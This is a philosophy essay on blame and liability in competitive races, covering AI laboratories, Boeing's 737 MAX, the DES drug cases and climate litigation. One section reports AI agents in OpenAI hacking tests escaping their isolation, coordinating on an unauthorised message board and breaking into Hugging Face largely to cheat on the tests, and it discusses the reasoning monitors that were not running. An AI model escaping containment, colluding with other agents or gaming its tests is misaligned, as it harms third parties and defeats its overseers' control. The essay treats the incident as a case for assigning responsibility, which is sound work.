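Kagan's method of multiplying a harm by the chance of causing it works for five contributors too, but dividing the total risk by five can badly mislead. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a separate 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of 9.6 percent, and if one leaves and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 7.8 percent. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same safety method, which has a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw. Four laboratories are then just as dangerous as five. Dividing by five gives each laboratory a share of about 2 percentage points in both cases, which is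 close to the effect of one laboratory leaving in the first case but far too high in the second, where leaving has no effect.

Budolfson's objection applies just as strongly when there are few contributors. A rival with spare computing power and willing investors acts as a buffer, like Richard's unsold shirts, and may completely make up for one company's absence. But the companies have less excuse than a shopper for not knowing about the buffer, because they know who their rivals are and can study their products.

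### An expected-harm calculation

Suppose a race carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, and one laboratory's withdrawal would reduce the risk to 9.5 percent if nothing else changed. The withdrawal would save 40 million lives in expectation (0.5 percent of 8 billion). It would most probably make no difference to whether the catastrophe occurred, but small changes in risk matter when the stakes are this high. Parfit makes the same point about a nuclear engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

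The rivals are unlikely to carry on exactly as before. If they hire the laboratory's staff and win over its customers, they might offset half the reduction in risk, so that it falls only to 9.75 percent. The laboratory might also have been the most careful of the group, and the others might become more careless without its example. If that adds half a percentage point, the risk ends up higher than at the start.

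| What happens | Risk | Expected deaths | Lives saved by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory stays | 10% | 800 million | – |
| It withdraws and nothing else changes | 9.5% | 760 million | 40 million |
| Rivals take up half the slack | 9.75% | 780 million | 20 million |
| Rivals also become more careless | 10.25% | 820 million | −20 million |

Once the rivals have made up for half of the withdrawal, a further increase in risk of a quarter of a percentage point would cancel the benefit. That is only about a fortieth of the remaining risk, so the withdrawal does more harm than good if it makes the others even 3 percent more dangerous. If the others instead felt less pressure and became 3 percent less dangerous, the withdrawal would save about 40 million lives rather than 20 million.

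In practice nobody can measure such a risk to the nearest quarter of a point, so a laboratory that is sure its restraint would make a difference, or sure that it wouldn't, probably hasn't thought enough about how its rivals would respond.

The table also leaves out time. Suppose a withdrawal left the risk at 10 percent but postponed any catastrophe by three months. In expectation, people would gain 200 million years of life, even if no one used the extra months to make AI safer. A full calculation would also subtract the years of life lost if the withdrawal delayed useful medical research.

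### When rivals cancel restraint and when they copy it

How rivals respond to restraint depends on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock, the main effect of a laboratory holding back is that its customers go to its rivals. In Chicken, holding back may even encourage the rivals to continue.

Restraint can achieve far more in an assurance game. Suppose B is 80 percent sure that A will test, just short of the 83 percent it needs, and is about to race. If A visibly starts a twelve-week test, B's confidence may rise above that threshold, in which case B will also test for twelve weeks. A's restraint then reduces the danger by more than A's own contribution to it, because it also changes what B does. A secret test would not have this effect, because B would not know about it.

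Glover calls it a "spiral" when the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. In a run on a currency, for instance, each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. The three laboratories fell into a spiral when one cut its testing and the others followed. Visible restraint might start a spiral in the other direction, though Glover admits that we often cannot predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

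Leaving a race can also make those who stay more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is highest and nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 80 percent with five teams and 75 percent with four. The four take more precautions because each has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose if its AI fails. This result assumes that no new team replaces the one that left, and that the team that left was no more careful than the rest.

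Glover thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" without considering what rivals will actually do can give disastrous advice. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be good if every state did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had.

### "Better us than them"

Amodei's essays argue in detail that things would be worse without his company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argues that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) explains how a careful company can make its rivals more careful. It can publish safety methods for them to adopt, attract talented people who care about responsible practices, and tell the public about the risks in detail. When candidates accept a job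 at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes it can make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

Amodei also acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without leading. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws on both points to argue that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to race to the top on safety as well, and that this leads others to run both races. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly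 inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade-off, especially when a company could influence its rivals from second place. He likes the effect on recruitment but worries that some candidates may praise a safety practice just to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

Amodei's experience of recruitment is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals, although he has a stake in the question. It doesn't show that this influence outweighs how much Anthropic speeds up the race. To compare the two, we would want to know whether rivals adopted safety practices because Anthropic did, and whether they moved up their own releases in response to Anthropic's. Even if the influence is the larger effect, that only supports being in the race. A company can exert some influence from behind, so it needs a further argument for trying to lead.

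Another difficulty is that every participant can make the same argument. Five laboratories might each enter a race because each believes it is more careful than the other four. At most one can be right, but all five have added to the competition. The argument also works only if the laboratory actually behaves differently from its rivals. If laboratory A says "better us than them" and then tests for four weeks like its rivals, the hospitals gain nothing from its presence.

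Glover's example of the chemist shows that taking the job can have less obvious bad side effects. If he takes it intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, he has to keep up a deception for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. He can still campaign against chemical weapons, but people will probably think him a hypocrite. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what his colleagues regard as respectable. Glover accepts that these side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do better to take the job. The heads of leading AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because many people notice what they do and some will imitate it.

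Another question is whether anyone should do harmful work just because a replacement would do more harm. Nefsky discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who can take a job in weapons research that will otherwise go to someone with fewer scruples. Many people think George still has a strong moral reason to refuse. Glover is doubtful, because other people may suffer when someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean. His concern carries more weight in a race that could kill millions of bystanders, but only if we have good evidence that the replacement would do more harm.

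That evidence can also go out of date. A laboratory that was once the most careful of five may later add only speed to the race, because its rivals have caught up on safety or because it has lowered its own standards to keep pace. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. But the argument "better us than them" would fail much earlier, as soon as the other companies would be no more dangerous without Anthropic than with it.

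## Deciding how much blame each participant bears

Parfit's example of the two gunmen suggests that a laboratory may be to blame for a harm that its own restraint would not have prevented. The example doesn't settle which participants deserve blame when a race ends badly, or how much each deserves. Most of the relevant philosophy concerns governments and companies, where many people each contribute a little to one decision. Much of it also applies to races, although rival companies, unlike colleagues, have nobody in charge of them all.

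### The problem of many hands

The name "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the results. Some people respond by blaming whoever is at the top, and others by blaming the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask what each official caused and did willingly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he adds that when a political leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for others at fault often stops. Blaming only the organisation means treating all its members as equally guilty or excusing them all.

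The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined this problem in software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a series of mistakes by different people. She describes three further obstacles to holding anyone accountable. People treat bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer, and companies claim all the rights of owning their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

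*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly than Thompson does. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think it occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but can't reasonably hold any individual responsible. A careful investigation might overcome the difficulty Thompson describes, but if the problem the book defines occurs, even a perfect investigation would find no individual to blame.

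Van de Poel explained the book's five conditions for responsibility in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*. Four of them are close to Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame: causation, knowledge, freedom to act differently and wrongdoing. The fifth is capacity, which a small child lacks. Van de Poel says people disagree about how to read these conditions, including whether it is enough that the agent could have known and whether failing to prevent a harm counts as causing it.

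### What a race does to the conditions for blame

A race leaves the capacity condition untouched. A company that can plan a product launch can also consider whether the product is safe.

Knowledge is harder to establish, because a new technology may fail in ways that nobody expected and a laboratory can't see how carelessly its rivals are working. But Thompson argues that an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Cutting corners to meet a deadline must be among the most common. So laboratory A can say that it didn't foresee how criminals would break into its hospital system, but it should have known that hurried testing might miss something.

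How free a participant is to act differently depends on the act. When a rival launches early, a company is under great pressure to release its own product sooner, but there is usually less pressure on what it tells customers about the product or on whether its managers pass on a warning.

A race also gradually changes what counts as wrongdoing. Once every laboratory tests for four weeks, four weeks starts to look normal, and a laboratory can argue that it met the usual standard. This defence is weak in the hospital example, because each laboratory thought twelve weeks was right before the others started shortening their tests. It is stronger for a laboratory that joined after four weeks had become normal.

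A race seems to weaken the causation condition most, since each participant can point to rivals who would have done the same harm. Thompson advises describing the outcome more specifically. It may be hard to find anyone who caused the environmental harm from a huge oil spill, but easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. He discusses the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The commission that investigated it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. In the hospital example, it is hard to say who caused the shutdown, but possible to identify who at each laboratory decided to skip the tenth week of testing.

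### Causing a harm that would have happened anyway

We can find the people who made the decision by asking a specific question, but we still need to connect that decision to the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the decision. This test works badly when more people contributed than were needed to cause the harm.

Suppose we change the hospital example so that criminals can do serious harm only if they shut down at least two of the three systems. If they shut down one, its hospitals can send patients to the others. A test in the tenth week would reveal the weaknesses, but all three laboratories skip it. The criminals attack all three systems and patients die. Each laboratory can truthfully say that the patients would have died even if it had run the test, because the other two skipped it. By the usual test of causation, none of the three caused the deaths,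 which can't be right.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use a different test, which legal theorists call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it to a participant A, we look for a set of things that actually happened, including A's choice, that were together enough to produce the harm. If the rest of the set would not have been enough without A's choice, that choice was a cause.

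| Choices actually made | Enough for the harm? | Still enough without A's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B skip the test | Yes | No |
| A and C skip the test | Yes | No |
| B and C skip the test | Yes | Yes, since A's choice is not in the set |
| All three skip the test | Yes | Yes |

A argues that the patients would have died even if it had run the test, because B and C both skipped it. But to be a cause, A only has to be a necessary part of one sufficient set, and it is a necessary part of two, the pair A and B and the pair A and C. The same is true of B and C, so all three laboratories helped to cause the deaths. If C had run the test while A and B skipped it, the patients would still have died, but C would not have been a cause. Braham and van Hees give an example with the same structure, in which three walkers help to rescue a jogger by lifting a fallen tree off him, although two could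 have lifted it.

Braham and van Hees conclude that we should apply the test to what each person actually did, because it can go wrong when applied to what people would have done. They imagine an assassin who poisons a man in the morning and a gunman who is ready to shoot him that afternoon if he hasn't taken the poison. The man takes it, so the gunman never fires. The gunman's plan was enough to guarantee the death, so a careless use of the test would count him as a cause. A company that says "If we hadn't built it, someone else would have" is in the poisoner's position, and a rival that built nothing caused none of the harm.

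### From cause to blame

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must have been a cause of the outcome, have chosen autonomously, and have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Choosing autonomously, for them, means little more than acting for reasons of one's own.

They make this last condition precise with the "avoidance potential" of an action. To find it, we list the ways the others might realistically have acted and count those in which this action would not have made the agent a cause of the harm. Suppose that in the hospital race the only realistic expectation was that both rivals would skip the test. If A also skips it, A is a cause, so skipping scores 0. If A runs the test, it isn't a cause, so testing scores 1. A is therefore responsible if it was reasonable to ask A to run the test. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

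None of the laboratories could have saved the patients by itself. Braham and van Hees accept this consequence. In a case much like that of Parfit's gunmen, one sniper could not have saved the victim, because the other was going to fire anyway, but he could have avoided being one of the killers. They also apply their definition to a shared pasture that herders ruin by grazing too many cows, although each herder does best by never cutting back. If each herder could reasonably have cut back far enough not to be a cause, everyone who helped cause the ruin is responsible for it. If this is right, a race that is a prisoner's dilemma need not leave the kind of gap that van de Poel and colleagues describe.

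Someone who cares only about results may find this unsatisfying, because a laboratory that merely avoids helping to cause the deaths has saved nobody. This is a good objection to using avoidance potential to decide what to do, but a weaker one to using it to assign blame, since we blame agents for what they did, and A did help to cause the deaths.

The definition also assumes that everyone knows which results would follow from each combination of choices, which is seldom true of a new technology. Nor does it specify how much can reasonably be asked of an agent. If a herder's family would starve unless he grazed some of his cows, he need not keep them all at home, though he might reasonably be asked to keep back a few. Similarly, twelve weeks of testing may be too much to ask of A, but the ten weeks that would have found the weakness may not be. Finally, the definition can establish that an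 agent bears some responsibility, but not how much.

We also have to decide whose conduct to examine, and from when. Braham and van Hees mention a puzzle about a man who promises to water his neighbour's plant and forgets, so the plant dies. If his omission was a cause because watering the plant would have saved it, then the Queen of England's omission was a cause too. We leave her out because nobody expected her to water it. The starting point matters as well. A committee member who voted against a bad decision may look innocent if we consider only the vote, but the committee could not have met if she hadn't agreed to join. Similarly, a laboratory that behaved better than its rivals in the final month of a race may have started the rush a year earlier, and a fair assessment of its share has to cover both periods.

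### Whether blame divides

If there were a fixed amount of blame for each harm, three equally guilty laboratories would each bear a third. If two other laboratories joined the race and were just as careless, each share would fall to a fifth. A laboratory could reduce its own blame by persuading a rival to skip the test.

It is hard to believe that a participant deserves less blame just because others did the same thing, and Levy and Savulescu's example of the thief and the shop employee counts against it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman goes further in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), holding that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. How much blame one participant deserves depends on what it did, what it knew and what else it could have done, and none of that changes when another participant does the same.

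The idea that blame comes in shares probably appeals to people partly because debts can be divided that way. If three laboratories owe the victims $30 million, each can pay $10 million, and the more one pays, the less remains for the others. Courts have to divide liability in some such way. But criticising one laboratory harshly doesn't reduce the criticism we can make of another.

A better version of the dilution claim is about causal responsibility. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern measure an agent's degree of causal responsibility by how close the agent's choice came to deciding the outcome. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the choice to be decisive. When all three laboratories skip the test, A's choice would have been decisive if one of the others had run it, so N is 1 and A's degree of responsibility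 is 1/2.

| Laboratories that skip the test (two are enough for the harm) | Changes needed before A's choice decides the outcome | Degree for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

Each laboratory's degree of responsibility falls as more of them skip the test, but the degrees don't add up to a fixed total. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a paper on how people make such judgements, also warns that this measure is not yet an account of blame, because it leaves out what the agents intended, what they could foresee and whether they had good reasons.

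These omissions matter a great deal in a race. Suppose A skips the test without knowing what its rivals will do. Its decision is equally careless whether one rival or four turn out to have been careless too, although its degree in the table ranges from 1 to 1/4. If A knew for certain that B and C had already skipped the test, it could reasonably think that its own choice added little danger. That knowledge would reduce A's blame, but a laboratory that did not know about its fellow contributors is no less to blame because there were many of them.

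Contributors need not all be equally to blame. In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Gregory Mellema (1988) tries to separate the factors that really affect a person's degree of responsibility from those that people only suppose to affect it. Among other subjects, he discusses the order in which members of a group act. In the original hospital example, the first laboratory to cut its testing had the least excuse, because no other had yet done so. The last went furthest below the standard they had all accepted, and left the other two the worst choice. It isn't obvious which deserves more blame, but we can judge each by what it did, without deciding the total amount of blame.

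The size of the harm is a poor guide to how much blame anyone bears. Thompson observes that when we have blamed everyone involved in a disaster as far as we fairly can, its enormity may still exceed the sum of what they did. There may be no more blame to find, though people often feel there must be. Skipping a test is still negligence rather than murder, even if a thousand people die.

### Blaming the race itself

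Perhaps the missing blame belongs to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes critics who deny that a group can be a moral agent apart from its members from those who think blaming groups is unfair to individuals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea for organised groups. On their view, a group is an agent if it has its own aims and beliefs and acts on them, which it can do when its members follow a procedure for reaching decisions.

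In Pettit's best-known example, three workers must decide whether to take a pay cut to buy a safety device. They agree to vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker answers no to a different question, so each opposes the pay cut. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the cut goes through. Pettit thinks anyone with a complaint can blame only the group, because each worker can truthfully say they opposed the cut.

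Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on whether the workers had to vote sincerely, which Pettit leaves out. If they could acceptably have voted no on every question to get the result they wanted, each could have avoided being a cause of the pay cut, and each is responsible. If they had a duty to say what they believed, as a panel of experts might, Pettit is right. A laboratory could be in the same position if separate teams each signed off one part of a product that none of them would have released as a whole. There would then be a good case for blaming the laboratory, even if we could not fairly blame anyone who worked there.

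Rival laboratories in a race have no common procedure for reaching decisions and no aims or beliefs as a group. So if we blame "the race", there is nobody to answer the criticism, feel guilty or do better next time.

We may still be able to blame the rivals for failing to organise. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for such a failure. In one of her examples, a man lies trapped and bleeding after a building collapses, and the strangers who find him can't agree on how to free him. Each method would have worked, but they settle on none, and he dies. No single stranger could have rescued him, but they should have formed a group that could decide. Van de Poel and colleagues have a similar category, "occasional collections", for people who have no common aim but whom we can reasonably expect to get together to prevent a harm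 or do some good.

Held's argument seems to apply to the three laboratories. They all preferred twelve weeks of testing, so what to agree on should have been fairly obvious, and with only three of them, a meeting would have been easy to arrange. The argument is weaker for a race with hundreds of participants, or one in which nobody can tell what an agreement should contain. There may also be legal obstacles. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support. A company that asked for that support and did not get it has a defence against Held's charge that is not available to rivals who never asked.

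Even where the charge succeeds, it adds to the blame for skipping the test and doesn't replace it. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for overlooking a similar point. The commission chose not to blame individuals and attributed the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination". It reported that nobody had shared information or pooled analysis, but often didn't say who should have done so. Thompson accepts that many faults lay in the organisations, but argues that we can't separate those faults from individuals' mistakes without finding out what each person decided and what else they could have done.

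### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a good case for making this separation because the rivalry behind it was intense and investigators later examined many of the decisions. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new plane.

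The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. 737 MAX planes flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

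The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported on their eighteen-month investigation in September 2020. They blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the plane. They also found that competition with Airbus had put great pressure on Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

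Rivalry explains a good deal of this, including why Boeing updated an old plane and why it was in a hurry. It also explains why Boeing was so anxious to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for pilots, which would have made the MAX less attractive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training.

But Boeing could have competed with Airbus's new plane without letting MCAS depend on one sensor when the aircraft carried two. After the crashes, it changed the software to compare both, kept the same engines and went on selling the plane. Boeing also chose to keep quiet about what it knew, though competition gave it a motive, since openness might have led to more training. The committee's staff reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS acting at the wrong time,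 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had been assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. It did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Airbus also shows why causing a harm is not enough to deserve blame. Its decision to launch the A320neo probably helped cause the crashes, since without it Boeing might not have built the 737 MAX. But there is nothing wrong with offering airlines a plane that burns less fuel. The FAA is more to blame, since the MAX could not have carried passengers without its approval. After the Lion Air crash, it let the plane keep flying even though its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. We can blame the FAA severely for this without blaming Boeing any less.

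The prosecutions addressed only a small part of what happened. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The department said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it, which is hard to reconcile with what the committee's staff had found four months earlier. In March 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

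In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then dropped the case in exchange for a further package worth about $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest. No individual has gone to prison for the crashes. The record fits Thompson's account of many hands better than van de Poel and colleagues', because the investigators found people who had made serious and avoidable mistakes, though most of those mistakes never went to trial.

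### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could hack. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. The models got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to cheat on the tests. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

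METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hacking campaign lasting several days. In a summary with the same title, the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but the agreement excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own inquiry. METR's findings are therefore detailed on what the agents did but provide little evidence about who at OpenAI was at fault.

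Some of the agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway, and a few refused to take part. This could be a reason to count them among the many hands, but Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that current AI systems are autonomous only in the sense that they can work without step-by-step instructions. They can't reflect on moral principles and commit themselves to them, so they lack the capacity that blame requires. Medsker and Virmani worry that people who explain an accident by a system's "autonomous behaviour" draw attention away from those who decided how to train it and what it could reach. Their worry updates Nissenbaum's complaint about blaming the computer. People who think the agents have some moral capacity can still agree about OpenAI's responsibility, because if blame isn't a fixed sum, blaming the agents doesn't make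 the company less to blame.

The main evidence about OpenAI's own choices is its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report's admissions are more credible because a company has reason to play down its own failures. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left out many of the protections it gives customers. In later tests, restoring some of them could reduce its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

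The rivalry between AI companies helps to explain why OpenAI was building such capable models so quickly, and Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. The rivalry explains less about the missing monitors. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date to meet. More monitoring would have taken computing power from other uses, and a company with no rivals might have minded that less. But OpenAI had already judged monitoring worthwhile in much of its other work, and it has published nothing to suggest that a competitor's conduct led it to make an exception here.

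On the knowledge condition, OpenAI as a company had enough information to foresee trouble, even if no one person did. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised access to the internet. On 5 July other staff opened a security incident after the agents had overloaded an internal system. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They unintentionally cleared it when they rebuilt the system, then allowed the tests to resume. The agents had a new board within days. Van de Poel and colleagues describe this possibility: a group can foresee a harm that no member could, because different members hold different pieces of the evidence.

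That is a reason to blame the company, but it doesn't yet excuse everyone in it. People there decided what to do with the May observations and were responsible for the rules about passing on such reports. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to a faster response, and says it has since clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It doesn't identify who decided what in May, so outsiders can't tell whether one person was negligent or several people did their jobs properly under bad rules.

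Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less serious incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies. If many companies make the same kind of mistake, something in their common situation probably encourages it. But this excuses OpenAI only slightly, because a competent manager should expect a fault that keeps recurring. The other companies are not to blame for tests that OpenAI failed to monitor, but since August 2026, any of them that leaves similar tests unmonitored can no longer say it did not know what might happen.

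## How courts divide liability among many contributors

Compensation, unlike blame, must add up to a fixed total, so somebody has to decide which participants pay and how much each owes. Courts have faced this problem in cases about hunters, drug companies and polluters, and they seldom accept "everyone did it" as a complete defence. Every rule they use is unfair to somebody, because either a firm pays for harm it may not have done or a victim goes without part of the money.

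### Two hunters

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up between them, both men fired towards Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which of the two guns it came from. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant caused the injury, and Summers couldn't prove it against either man.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California nonetheless upheld a judgment against both Tice and Simonson. Both had been careless, and if each could escape liability by pointing out that the pellet might be the other's, Summers would get nothing. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof, so that each man had to show that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

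Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. This protects victims well, but a wrongdoer who still has money may end up covering the shares of those who don't.

### Two hundred drug companies

About 200 companies made DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more. Judith Sindell developed a malignant tumour and could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. When her case reached the Supreme Court of California, only five companies were involved in the appeal, so the one that had injured her might not have been in court. The judges decided that they could not apply the rule for the two hunters unchanged.

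The court also rejected her claim that the companies had acted in concert. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but it considered this common practice in industry, not evidence of a tacit agreement to test badly. The three laboratories in the hospital example could make the same defense, because each matched its rivals' four weeks of testing without any agreement to do so.

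In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court created market-share liability by a vote of four to three. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug DES, each pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills that caused the injury. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

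Under the market-share rule, a company may have to pay a plaintiff even though it very probably played no part in her injury, as Justice Richardson objected in his dissent. But the result is fairer over many cases. Suppose 100 women each lost $1 million, and one company sold 10 percent of the drug. It probably injured about ten of them, doing about $10 million of damage. Under the rule, it owes each of the 100 women 10 percent of her loss, or $100,000, for a total of $10 million.

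The plaintiff must still sue enough of the industry. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), a woman used the market-share rule against one company with 10 percent of the market and lost, because there was a 90 percent chance that another company had made the drug.

### A loss of $1 million

Proportionate liability, also called several liability, limits each wrongdoer's payment to its own share of the responsibility, which a judge or jury usually bases on fault. In 1986 California voters adopted this rule for harms such as pain and suffering, but kept joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills.

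Suppose a victim has lost $1 million and one of the firms she sues has 10 percent of the market. Firms with another 30 percent can also pay, but those with the remaining 60 percent are bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. For simplicity, suppose too that every firm was careless and that each firm's share of the fault equals its share of sales.

| Rule | What the firm with 10 percent pays | What the victim receives |
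|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | $1 million if she proves that it made the product that harmed her, otherwise nothing | $1 million or nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $1 million at first, and $250,000 in the end if the firms that can pay split the loss by sales | $1 million |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Market-share liability | $100,000 | $400,000, if a court accepts that 40 percent of the market is substantial |

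Under joint and several liability, the other firms pay the missing $600,000. Under the last two rules, the victim goes without it. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), another woman harmed by DES asked the California court to make up the shortfall by increasing every defendant's share, which in our example would make the firm pay $250,000. The court refused because it wanted each company to pay for roughly the damage its own products had done.

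If the firm had ignored early warnings and a jury put its share of the fault at 30 percent, proportionate liability would cost it $300,000. Market-share liability would still cost it $100,000, because a firm's share under that rule doesn't depend on how careless it was.

### A drop in the ocean

Polluters can also argue in their defence that their own contribution is too small to matter. The Dutch government did so when Urgenda, an environmental group, sued to make the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. The government pointed out that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's and that other countries would go on emitting.

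In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the country's emissions were too small to matter. It upheld an order to cut them by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court held that each country is responsible for its own part, and reasoned that if it accepted the government's defence, every country could use it. It added that no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more of the amount that the world can still emit without dangerous warming.

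In a technology race, too, every contributor could use the same excuse, but cutting one contribution does not always reduce the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming no matter who else is emitting. If five laboratories rely on the same flawed safety method, however, the risk may not fall at all when one withdraws.

The defence did better in a case against Shell. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company to cut its emissions by 45 percent from their 2019 level by 2030, including those from customers burning its fuel. The Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions under the general standard of care in Dutch law (Lexxion, *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024*, 2024), but held that it could not bind Shell to 45 percent or any other figure. It reasoned that the 45 percent figure "does not apply to every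 country and every business sector individually" (quoted in New Law Journal, 2024).

The appeal judges also noted that Shell could meet a target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other companies would take over that trade, leaving the world's emissions unchanged. The argument that others would sell the fuel helped Shell avoid a specific order, though it did not free Shell from its duty.

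Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had sued Shell, took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In October 2026 the case was still pending there, according to Donovan (2026), in *Big Oil on Trial*. Meanwhile, a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas, as Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

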